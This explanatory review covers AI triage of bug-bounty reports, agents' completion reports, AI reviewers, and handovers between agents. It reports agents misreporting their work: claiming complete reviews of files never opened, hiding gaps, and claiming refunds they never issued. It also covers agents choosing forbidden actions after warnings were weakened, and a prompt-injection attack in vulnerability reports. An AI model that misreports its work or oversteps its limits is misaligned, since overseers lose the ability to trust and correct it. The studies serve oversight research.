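Reports from strangers can also contain instructions to the language model that reads them, such as an order to rate the flaw as critical. Elastic considers this the most likely attack on its system, so it doesn't let the agent contact reporters or approve payments. The agent's assessment goes into an internal comment for an engineer, and a successful attack therefore produces a bad recommendation but no payment.

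### What the remedies cost honest reporters

Companies are also trying to reduce the number of reports they receive. GitHub split its bug bounty program into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google paused submissions in October. Apple caps the number of open reports, and this cap reportedly blocked a valid finding about macOS.

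Pausing the intake of vulnerability reports turns away every reporter, whatever they have found. An honest reporter can wait, but the flaw stays unfixed in the meantime and someone else may find it. Publishing the flaw instead would alert users and attackers at the same time.

A cap on open reports is gentler, but it can restrict good researchers more than people who send nonsense. Suppose each researcher may have five reports open, and a valid report stays open for three months until the fix is out. A researcher who sends only valid reports can then submit no more than 20 a year, while someone who sends nonsense may have each report closed within a day and can then send another. The slower the company is at fixing flaws, the fewer a good researcher can report. A cap would be fairer if reports stopped counting against it once the company had confirmed them.

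Ending rewards removes the reason to gamble on weak reports, but it also hurts people who did good work for the money. Curl still gets plenty of reports without paying, but it stopped paying when searching for flaws had just become very easy. Projects may still need to pay for flaws that take an expert weeks to find.

HackerOne now requires an identity check before anyone can submit to a bounty programme. This makes it harder to start again under a new name after a string of bad reports. It also excludes people who don't want to give their name or don't have accepted documents. That could be a loss for a project like curl, where most reports come from first-time reporters, many of whom use pseudonyms. HackerOne's programmes that don't pay bounties are still open to everyone.

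The Firedancer project, which makes software for running the Solana cryptocurrency network, charges 1 SOL (Solana's currency) per report. A charge discourages weak reports because people who send them lose money on average. If the charge is worth $100 and the bounty is $1,000, sending a report is profitable on average only if it has more than a 10% chance of earning the bounty. If the project refunds the charge for valid reports, the charge also meets Spence's condition that a signal should cost less for people who have the quality it signals.

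Honest reporters without much money may still be unable to risk the charge, and they lose both the charge and the bounty if their report is wrongly closed. A project that keeps the charge also makes a little money from each report it rejects. Where there is no bounty, as at curl, a charge would put off nearly everyone, including the user who notices a flaw by chance and only wants to help.

The evidence so far best supports requiring a working reproducer. Building one used to be hard, but Stenberg writes that it now takes "a prompt or two". A reproducer therefore no longer shows much effort, but unlike a long description it is still useful, because the recipient can run it and an invented flaw will fail that test. The requirement adds little work for honest reporters in most cases, though it may exclude someone who has found a flaw that appears only on unusual hardware or with unlucky timing.

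A reproducer doesn't show how severe a flaw is. All 45 findings in Anthropic's email came with one, but 40 were not vulnerabilities by curl's standard. A project could also ask reporters to name an existing application that the flaw affects. Maintainers could check the answer, and the requirement would filter out many reports that depend on option sequences nobody uses. But finding such an application can take longer than finding the flaw, and some honest reporters would give up.

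## AI agents' reports on their own work, and the AI reviewers that read them

Curl's maintainers can run a reproducer to see whether a reported flaw exists. But an AI agent's report on a job it has just finished mostly describes things nobody watched, such as which files the agent opened or whether a test passed. Developers increasingly hand whole tasks to agents and come back to read the report, and a second AI model often reads it first.

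### From the task to the completion report

Suppose a developer asks an agent to look for security problems in a billing program. The agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model tools. The model writes a command to open a file, and the surrounding program runs the command and adds the output to the model's *context*, the text the model works from. The model then writes its next command, and this cycle may repeat for hundreds of rounds. The job ends when the model writes a message without a command, and that message is called the completion report.

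The surrounding program also keeps a *transcript* of every command and output, which is good evidence of what the agent did, though people rarely have time to read it. The report is short and readable, but the model writes it like any other text, and normally nothing checks it against the transcript. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) explains that the software coordinating such agents confirms only that an agent followed the protocol and said it was finished, which is no evidence that the work is correct.

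A reviewing model may then accept the work, return it or involve a person. Its developers can give it only the report, add the transcript, or let it run tests on the finished work, and this choice heavily affects which problems it can catch.

### Reviews that left files unread

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) tested 12 models on five jobs. Each job was to review a folder of files and write a one-page brief. Eight were commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Grok-4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each ran in its maker's software. The other four models had downloadable weights and ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents.

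Each of the five jobs came with a folder of files: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a company's cloud configuration (100), a check on whether a payments service was ready for release (221), a review of mathematical proofs (240), and a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work (519). Each folder fit into the context of every commercial model, so agents running those models had room to read every file. The instructions did not pressure the agents and asked them to state how they had scoped the review. The researchers planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off.

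To detect unread files, the researchers identified lines of text that occur in only one file. They counted a file as opened if one of these lines appeared in the output of any command. The test is lenient because one line from a long file is enough, even if it came from a search, and anything a helper agent read counts too. Seeing only a file's name does not count.

Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three jobs that involved code. In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. Skipping files isn't necessarily a fault, since a good search can sometimes replace reading, so the researchers checked whether the reports were honest about it. A language model compared each of the 774 reports with the list of unread files and classified what the agent had disclosed. The researchers ran this step eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed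 for 91% of the reports.

### False claims and undisclosed gaps

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

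The last row contains the false claims. In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported having read all 240 "in full". Undisclosed gaps are subtler. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but didn't disclose that it had not opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 once reported honestly that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it identified the largest group it had not read.

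Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it contains a false claim or fails to disclose a gap. They found that 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or made a false claim, whereas Grok-4.6 made false claims in about 10% of its incomplete runs but left the gap undisclosed in 66%. A reviewer with the transcript can refute a false claim by finding one unopened file. An undisclosed gap is harder to catch because no sentence in the report is false, so the reviewer has to compare the transcript with the original assignment.

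A claim of complete coverage is therefore weak evidence. If all 366 agents that opened every file claimed a complete review, there would be 775 such claims, including the 409 false ones, and 47% would be true. Reading the claim would raise an overseer's estimate of the chance of a complete review from 32% to 47%.

The false claims often concealed real problems. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. That figure pools all five jobs, so it may partly reflect which jobs produced the most false claims. Agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 2% of the others. The miss rate was also high after honest disclosures, though their readers at least know to look again. That rate may also partly reflect the mix of jobs, because many of the disclosures came from the proof review,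 where the defects were harder to find.

Opening every file didn't guarantee careful reading either. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers compared agents that had to share the work among helper agents with agents that had to work alone. Agents with helpers left fewer reviews incomplete (195 out of 600, compared with 342 out of 600), but their reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading more often (94%, compared with 81%). Smyth and colleagues conclude that helpers don't make agents more honest. An overseer would still have been better off with helpers, because there were fewer misleading reports overall (183, compared with 276).

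### What the study leaves open

The study measures mismatches between an agent's report and its transcript, which requires no assumption about intent. It can't distinguish an agent trying to deceive from one that ends its work with the kind of text that usually ends a finished review.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training might produce the mismatch. If a model's training rewards convincing reports and nobody checks the work behind them, the model can learn to claim success without achieving it. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported, so the difference between doing and claiming never mattered. The researchers tested neither explanation. OpenAI has blamed false claims by its earlier o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and began rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models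 still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

The rates also shouldn't be applied to all agent work. The researchers chose large folders because small ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they adjusted the jobs while testing them mainly on Claude Opus.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. In a separate collection of claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. One agent reported that its change would ensure certain database tables existed, but its code discarded every instruction for creating them. Sorting out such a problem took 4.3 more messages from the user on average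 and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

False reports may be rarer where somebody else can check the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined agents that had failed at simulated customer-service tasks. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 47% of the failed agents made a claim that the database contradicted, such as having issued a refund. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% did. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

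### Why one model accepts another's mistake

A reviewer that sees only a false report may have no evidence against it. But a reviewer that has all the evidence can also accept a mistake, because it would have made the same one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures such shared errors by comparing the answers of more than 350 models. One of its datasets covers 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked a wrong answer at random. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies.

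Suppose a reviewer checks answers by working out its own, and also gets half of the questions the writer missed wrong. If both give the same wrong answer on 60% of those shared misses, the reviewer accepts 30% of the writer's mistakes. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would accept about 17%. Chance is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, including people.

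Kim and colleagues also had individual models judge the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same error. It underrated more accurate models.

Two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated, so a measure of similarity has to allow for that. If two models are each right 90% of the time, chance alone makes both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which is 82% agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from the formula

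similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Models that agree on 91% of questions would score (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. The study's measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real quality, since the better models also resembled the judges more. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice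 version of the test. Like Kim's team, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

Adding more judges therefore helps less than one might expect. In a bank of ten AI judges, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between any two judges' errors. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same information gives

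10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Using a different kind of program may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automatic judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Some of these may not be errors, since the human raters who supplied the correct scores sometimes disagreed.

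These results all come from models that answered questions or graded answers without a transcript to check or tests to run. They show that models share blind spots, but not how often a reviewer with a transcript or tests will miss something.

### A shop run by one agent and managed by another

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a deployment in which one AI agent oversaw another. Claudius, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase it worked alone and lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a managing agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius had to report to Seymour Cash and ask it to approve financial decisions.

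Seymour Cash, the manager, refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Someone who tracked only discounts would have thought the manager was much stricter than it was.

Anthropic doesn't report how many of the approved requests were bad for the business. But with an approval rate of about 89%, an approval can't be good evidence that a request was sound unless nearly all the requests were sound. If half of 100 requests were bad and every refusal was correct, the manager would refuse 11 of the 50 bad requests and approve the other 39, so 44% of the 89 approved requests would be bad.

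Anthropic noted that the two agents had many of the same blind spots, as expected of agents that share an underlying model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On some nights, the agents' reports to each other also turned into a feedback loop of increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence" that lasted until morning.

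The shop did become more profitable, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager, and gives more credit to procedures and tools. Claudius now had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, and its inventory system always showed what it had paid for an item. These changes brought in facts from outside the conversation, which another opinion from the same model could not do. The effect of each change is uncertain because there was no comparison shop, Anthropic also switched to newer models and improved the instructions, and employees grew tired of haggling.

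### Reading the report, reading the transcript and running tests

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests a reviewer that sees only the final report. Mohammadi took error-free runs of a simulated customer-service desk and inserted one fault into each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. For these four types, a judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, but it flagged the fault-free versions of the same runs just as often, so it did not distinguish faulty runs from fault-free ones. The data-processing inequality predicts this result, because the reply did not depend on the fault.

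The same model did much better when it had the transcript and was told to check every step, flagging all 200 of these faults and none of 100 fault-free runs. It was still poor at checking the reply itself, catching only 18% of the cases in which the agent had promised the customer something without any basis. The model was fairly small, and the desk had a short written procedure that made each step easy to check.

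AI reviewers can judge poorly even when they have the transcript. Advani gave five judge models the full record of customer-service runs and tried five different prompts. Given one false success and one real one, the best combination of model and prompt would have ranked the false one as more suspicious only about 65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A simple program that looked only at word frequencies reached 83%. The judges relied on the agents' confident closing messages. They included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now old.

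A newer model with more specific instructions did well on reports from real work. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an agent's report and transcript and asked whether the report contained unfaithful claims. The model scored about 80% on a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found. The score rose to 93% when they instead had it list the checkable claims and compare each with the transcript, looking for known kinds of misreporting. The correct answers came from people who had read the same transcripts, so the score doesn't cover problems that a transcript can't reveal.

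*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix software faults. Of these, 101 were defective, most often because the agent had left something out. In one case, the software was supposed to reject any value other than true or false. The agent added a check and a test, and the code looked right, but the check accepted the number 1 because the programming language treats it as equal to "true".

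Reviewers that saw only the changed code let most omissions through, and the smallest accepted all nine omissions in one set. When GPT-4.1 received an organised summary listing possible gaps that nobody had verified, it caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the good fixes. When reviewers received the results of the projects' official tests, five of six caught more defects and rejected fewer good fixes, and two made no mistakes on 122 attempts.

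Such tests usually don't exist when an agent delivers new work, so Guo and colleagues also tried an automated system that writes its own tests. It caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the good fixes. Getting a reliable test is therefore the main difficulty, because even a weak reviewer can use one.

A reviewer that can write and run its own tests works more like a careful programmer. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 code changes that had all passed the usual tests. By stricter standards, 55 of the changes were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at its highest tested effort setting, which was the lowest rate of any model and setting tested. At each of these settings, it rejected only two of the 35 correct changes.

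That review is useful but far from conclusive. If one change in six is wrong to begin with, about one in eleven of the changes Opus accepts at high effort would still be wrong. Rejections are more informative, since about two in three rejected changes would be wrong. The true miss rate may be lower than 45%. For 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the stricter test may require something that the original request did not, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable.

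Remembering the official fix may also make capable reviewers more likely to accept wrong changes. In the study, Opus often remembered the fix from its training data. It accepted 71% of the wrong changes in reviews where this memory seemed to play a part, compared with 46% in the others. Opus may have compared changes with the remembered fix instead of checking them, though those reviews may just have involved harder cases.

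### Which model should review which

A good enough reviewer can improve the work even if it can't run anything. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each program and either corrected it or returned it unchanged. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

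| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When Claude reviewed Codex's programs, it repaired 26 and broke five; when Codex reviewed Claude's, it repaired three and broke 13. A reviewer that can change the work can do harm, particularly when the writer is the stronger model. Codex improved its own programs considerably when it reviewed them, so a review can help even when the same model writes and reviews. On these problems, letting Claude write the program without a review worked best. It cost 23 cents per problem and produced slightly better results than having Claude correct Codex's work, which cost 44 cents.

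Models share many errors but not all, so a reviewer from another company should find some mistakes that the writer's own model would miss. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%.

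That gain could come from GPT-5.4 being a different model from the writer's or from its being a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, and a lightweight Google model was no better a reviewer than the writer's own model. The experiment is small, but like the programming results, it suggests that a reviewer's ability matters at least as much as its independence.

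## What is lost when AI systems pass a report from one to another

A report may pass through several models before it reaches the overseer. For example, a coding agent may report to a reviewer, which sends its verdict to a coordinating agent, which writes the summary a manager reads. The first report may already be false, as agents' completion reports often are. But even an accurate report changes along the way, because each model selects what to include. Experiments from 2026 found that some kinds of content pass through such a chain almost unchanged, while others are mostly lost after a step or two.

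### A news story retold 100 times

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, built a version of the telephone game, in which players whisper a message down a line. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city that will spend $4.7 million on three libraries, and marked 26 items in it, including names, dates, sums, quotations and hedges (words that signal doubt, such as "likely"). They gave the story to a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received only the first copy's message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the whole chain 100 times and counted the items that survived.

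On average, about 8.7 of the 26 items remained at the end, and the text had shrunk to about 50 words. Nearly all of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The models mostly deleted material without replacing it, so the final text was still recognisably about the libraries.

The table groups the items by half-life, the number of retellings after which an item has an even chance of having disappeared.

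| Kind of item | Half-life |
|---|---|
| Places, organisations, sums of money, quantities | More than 100 retellings |
| People's names, dates, vote counts | 7 to 57 retellings |
| Percentages, durations, quotations, claims, hedges | 1 to 3 retellings |

The city's name survived in every chain. Hedges and claims disappeared fastest, with a half-life of a single retelling.

At the end of each chain, the researchers asked the model to present the information to a human reader, which raised the average only from 8.7 items to 8.8. The last model had only the 50-word version to work from, so by the data-processing inequality it could not restore what earlier steps had cut.

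Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people online for each type of text and showed them either the original or a retold version. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the retold one. Most readers of the retold story still knew what the project would cost, but only 1% could name the councilman who had opposed it. They did notice that the story contained too little information.

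Readers of a different set of texts, about artificial sweeteners, rated the retold versions 0.6 to 0.9 points more credible than the originals on a seven-point scale. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers wrote the originals to sound either very hesitant or very certain.

### How doubt disappears

The sweetener texts came from a second experiment, in which ten short texts gave the same facts in wording that ranged from extreme hesitation to absolute certainty. Their assertiveness started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 retellings, the hesitant texts had become firmer and the overconfident ones milder, until all of them scored close to 4.4.

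If all messages arrive sounding equally sure, the reader can't tell from the wording how sure the first sender was. This is worse for the reader than a chain that makes every message sound a little too confident, because a reader who knows about a constant exaggeration can correct for it.

The loss matters most for escalations, because they call for a person to act before the facts are settled. Suppose an overseer receives 100 escalations and has time to investigate 50. Five of the 50 tentative ones point to a real problem, as do 45 of the 50 firm ones. If the original wording is kept, the overseer can investigate the firm ones and find 45 of the 50 real problems. If all 100 sound alike, the overseer can only pick 50 at random and will find about 25.

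An overseer can also use a hedge to decide what to do next. An overseer who reads "the backup may be incomplete" should test the backup, but should make a new one if the message is "the backup is incomplete." The following invented messages show how a warning can turn into a flat statement.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original warning | The payroll backup finished, but the file is 40% smaller than usual and may be missing records. Nobody has tested it. Please test it before we wipe the old server on Friday. |
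| First retelling | The payroll backup finished. The file is smaller than usual, so a test before Friday's server wipe may be worthwhile. |
| Second retelling | The payroll backup finished, with a smaller file than usual. We wipe the old server on Friday. |
| Third retelling | Payroll backup complete. Server wipe on schedule for Friday. |

Nothing in the last version is false, but the escalation has become a routine status report.

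The final rewrite for a human can itself distort a report. Another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments started with an anxious social media post about changing jobs. After 100 retellings, the post still read as anxious in 96% of the chains. The model then rewrote it for a human reader, after which it read as anxious in only 27% and as hopeful in 55%. These figures may not carry over to incident reports, which are very different from such posts, but any summary for an overseer goes through a similar step.

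### From "must" to "maybe"

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested messages closer to real escalations. A reviewing model finds a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval for sending a document to another company. A second model writes the handover, and a third chooses what to do after seeing the handover but not the full policy. In one example, the handover describes the approval as a formality that can wait until after the deadline. The third model acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the document anyway.

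The reviewer found the problem in all 1,296 runs. When the handover carried the finding unchanged, the third model never chose a forbidden action. When the second model simulated several rounds of summarising, the handover weakened or lost the requirement in 97.2% of runs, and the third model chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. Handovers that left someone later in the line to sort out the approval weakened the requirement less often, in 76.7% of runs, but led to forbidden actions in 60.8%.

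The rates of forbidden action depend partly on the set-up, because under the third model's instructions, a caveat alone was not an obstacle. The rates also varied widely between models. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while one version of a DeepSeek model chose one in 58% of runs.

Sun and colleagues then gave the third model some badly weakened handovers along with an instruction to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although the handovers were just as poor. An overseer therefore can't conclude that the reports were sound because nothing went wrong, and the next program to read the same handover may not have the instruction to check.

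Doubt can also disappear when a program stores a remark for later use. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied two commercial products that extract "facts" from conversations for AI agents to look up. In the test conversations, someone mentions that Alice has become an administrator. She later loses that role, but the conversation doesn't mention it. Both products stored the promotion as a plain fact, with no sign that it might be out of date. An agent relying on the stored facts then wrongly granted 69% of access requests with one product and 75% with the other, though each figure comes from only 16 requests.

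Kwon also varied the wording directly. Five models wrongly granted 81% of requests when their notes described Alice as an administrator without a hedge. When the wording was "probably an admin", the rate was between 0% and 40%. Models respond to hedges, so removing one can change what the next agent does.

### When passing on a probability is enough

An obvious remedy is for each agent to attach a number showing how sure it is. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) reports that passing on a signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every model tested. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) examine when such a number gives the next agent all the information it needs.

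In the monitoring task, a machine is equally likely to be faulty or healthy. Three agents each see a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three see the result of one shared inspection. Each agent reports a probability that the machine is faulty, and a formula combines the reports.

Suppose the inspection is right 75% of the time and everything points to a fault. The inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1. Each sensor multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, so each agent reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the two extra counts and leaves 38 to 1, or 97.4%. Someone who had seen every reading would reach the same figure. For n agents, the rule is

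joint odds = (product of the agents' odds) / (odds from shared evidence)ⁿ⁻¹

With two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model as the agents, this rule gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. Without the correction, the example would give 99.7%, the same kind of overconfidence as when the warehouse programs count one sensor reading twice.

The method works because the sensors' errors are independent given the machine's true state, so a mistake by one sensor doesn't make a mistake by another more or less likely. Each reading therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and a probability records that factor completely.

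### When the readings themselves have to travel

In Chu and Shen's compatibility task, one agent has the specifications of the product a customer ordered and another has those of the product the supplier delivered. The delivered product is compatible if its connector matches and its capacity and temperature ratings are sufficient. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a model that compared them gave the right answer in all 60. Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as combining the probabilities, because 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible under the task's rules.

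The Qwen agents' probabilities were correct, but neither half of the evidence is very informative without the other. A simpler example with two sensors shows why. Suppose a plant has two control computers, each independently equally likely to be in mode A or mode B. The plant is faulty exactly when the modes differ. Each computer has its own sensor that reads its mode, and each sensor's program reports the probability of a fault.

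| Sensor 1 reads | Sensor 2 reads | Probabilities reported | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50% and 50% | Healthy |
| A | B | 50% and 50% | Faulty |
| B | A | 50% and 50% | Faulty |
| B | B | 50% and 50% | Healthy |

The first program reads that its own computer is in mode A, but the other computer is equally likely to be in A or B, so the only honest answer is 50%. It would give the same answer for mode B. The two reports are therefore identical in all four rows and carry zero bits about the fault, so no formula for combining them can help. The two readings together are enough to determine whether the fault is present, because they carry one bit about it.

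Real evidence often mixes the two kinds. Chu and Shen tested nine such mixtures and calculated how much information the probabilities should lose in each. For the larger Qwen model, the measured loss was within 0.03 bits of the calculated loss in all nine, so a designer who understands how the evidence fits together can predict how much information is lost by forwarding only conclusions.

Forwarding everything also has drawbacks. In a third task, one agent had an error code and another had a manual with 16 or 64 entries. Under a tight limit on message length, sending as much of the manual as would fit gave 74 correct answers out of 100, while letting the first agent ask about its code gave 100. Writing the manual more compactly removed this advantage because the whole manual then fit. But when the manual had 1,024 entries, a model that received all of them still got three of 25 answers wrong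 until the researchers allowed it more room to reason.

Asking helps only if the message includes the details needed for an answer. Google's small Gemma model left the error code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, and it did slightly worse when it asked than when it received part of the manual.

### What structured handovers keep

A structured handover has fixed fields that the sender must fill in. Sun and colleagues used four: whether to stop, what is missing, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Summaries that kept such a structure weakened the requirement in 27.8% of runs instead of 97.2%, and none led to a forbidden action. Adding all four fields to damaged handovers raised the share of runs in which the third model recognised the obstacle from 6.2% to 99.2%. The instruction to stop mattered most, as recognition was only 40.6% when that field alone was left out.

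Fields protect details that a short summary tends to drop. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had models summarise workplace conversations in at most 25 words. The conversations contained practical facts, such as times and decisions, and qualifying remarks, such as "not confirmed" or "for the coordinator only". On a scale from 0 (all lost) to 1 (all kept word for word), GPT-5-mini scored 0.997 for the facts but 0.69 for the qualifying remarks. The three main models tested dropped between 25% and 39% of the qualifying remarks entirely.

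The same study tested whether a later agent disclosed private information. GPT-5-mini did so in 58 of 288 cases when the only safeguard was an instruction to preserve the restrictions. When each fact had a field listing who was allowed to see it, there were no disclosures in 48 cases. But the researchers had filled in that field from the correct answers. When they reversed its contents, 44 of 48 cases led to a disclosure. A field therefore makes a restriction harder to lose, but it still has to be filled in correctly.

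A form also can't supply what the writer hasn't worked out. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had models play 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, which is enough to state the rules of any of the games. All six models learned less when they had to rely on notes. For four of them, including GPT-6 Astra, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds.

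Liu then separated the possible causes. A new agent that received the complete record of earlier rounds did about as well as the agent that had played them, so changing agents caused little or no loss. For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When the writer could read the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra in the games where each had lost most. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol for a structured list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not help.

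Sun's fields worked and Liu's list did not because the tasks differ. In Sun's tests, the reviewer had already identified the problem, so a field only had to preserve it. In Liu's games, a rule might become apparent only after several rounds. An agent that had seen one round had too little information to identify which observations would matter, so it left them out, and later agents could not recover them. An early sign of a slow fault in a computer system could be lost in the same way, because the first program to detect it would have no evidence that it was important.

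Notes can pass on mistakes as well. When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the error 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. Summaries can also add rules that nobody made. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) reports restrictions with no basis in the record in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries by two models, and baseless permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. These rates are low, but a false permission could remove the need for an escalation. The original instructions said vaguely that some actions need approval. In one set of tests, a version that explained where requirements come from cut baseless restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3%.

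Attaching the evidence makes such errors easier to find but adds to the reading. *Handoff Debt* (2026) compares ways for one coding agent to take over another's unfinished work. A complete log spares the new agent from repeating failed attempts but is long and full of irrelevant detail. Structured notes are easier to inspect but can omit crucial evidence or lead the new agent to trust the old one's interpretation too much.

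*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a worker's written report with computer records, marks the source of each fact and keeps contradictions visible. In 13 test cases, the system's reports contained much less misinformation than a language model's direct summary of the same material. The researchers estimated that the two were about equally useful, but did not test whether people worked better with the system's reports.

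### Two or three steps instead of a hundred

Few real reports pass through 100 models. An alert may take only two or three steps, going from a monitor to a triage agent to a summary. The total loss in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains is therefore a poor estimate of the loss in ordinary reporting, but the half-lives are still informative. If a hedge has an even chance of disappearing at each step, only one in eight hedges survives three steps, while nearly all place names do.

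Even that estimate depends on the set-up. Ghafouri and Ferrara used one model and told it to share the important parts, without saying what the information was for. A triage agent told to preserve uncertainty might do better, and one with a 25-word limit might do worse. Real agents can often open the original ticket, but the model in the experiment could not.

Tests of short chains give mixed results. Sun and colleagues found the requirement weakened in 25% of handovers after one simulated step of light summarising, and in all of them after two steps of normal summarising. The number of steps may not explain the difference, because the procedures also differed in wording and format, and a single model produced all the steps in one response. Wang and colleagues ran real chains of three agents. When each agent could read the whole previous message, the further loss of qualifying remarks between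 the first and third steps was small enough that it could be due to chance. When each agent could recall only part of the message, the score for qualifying remarks fell by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for a DeepSeek model.

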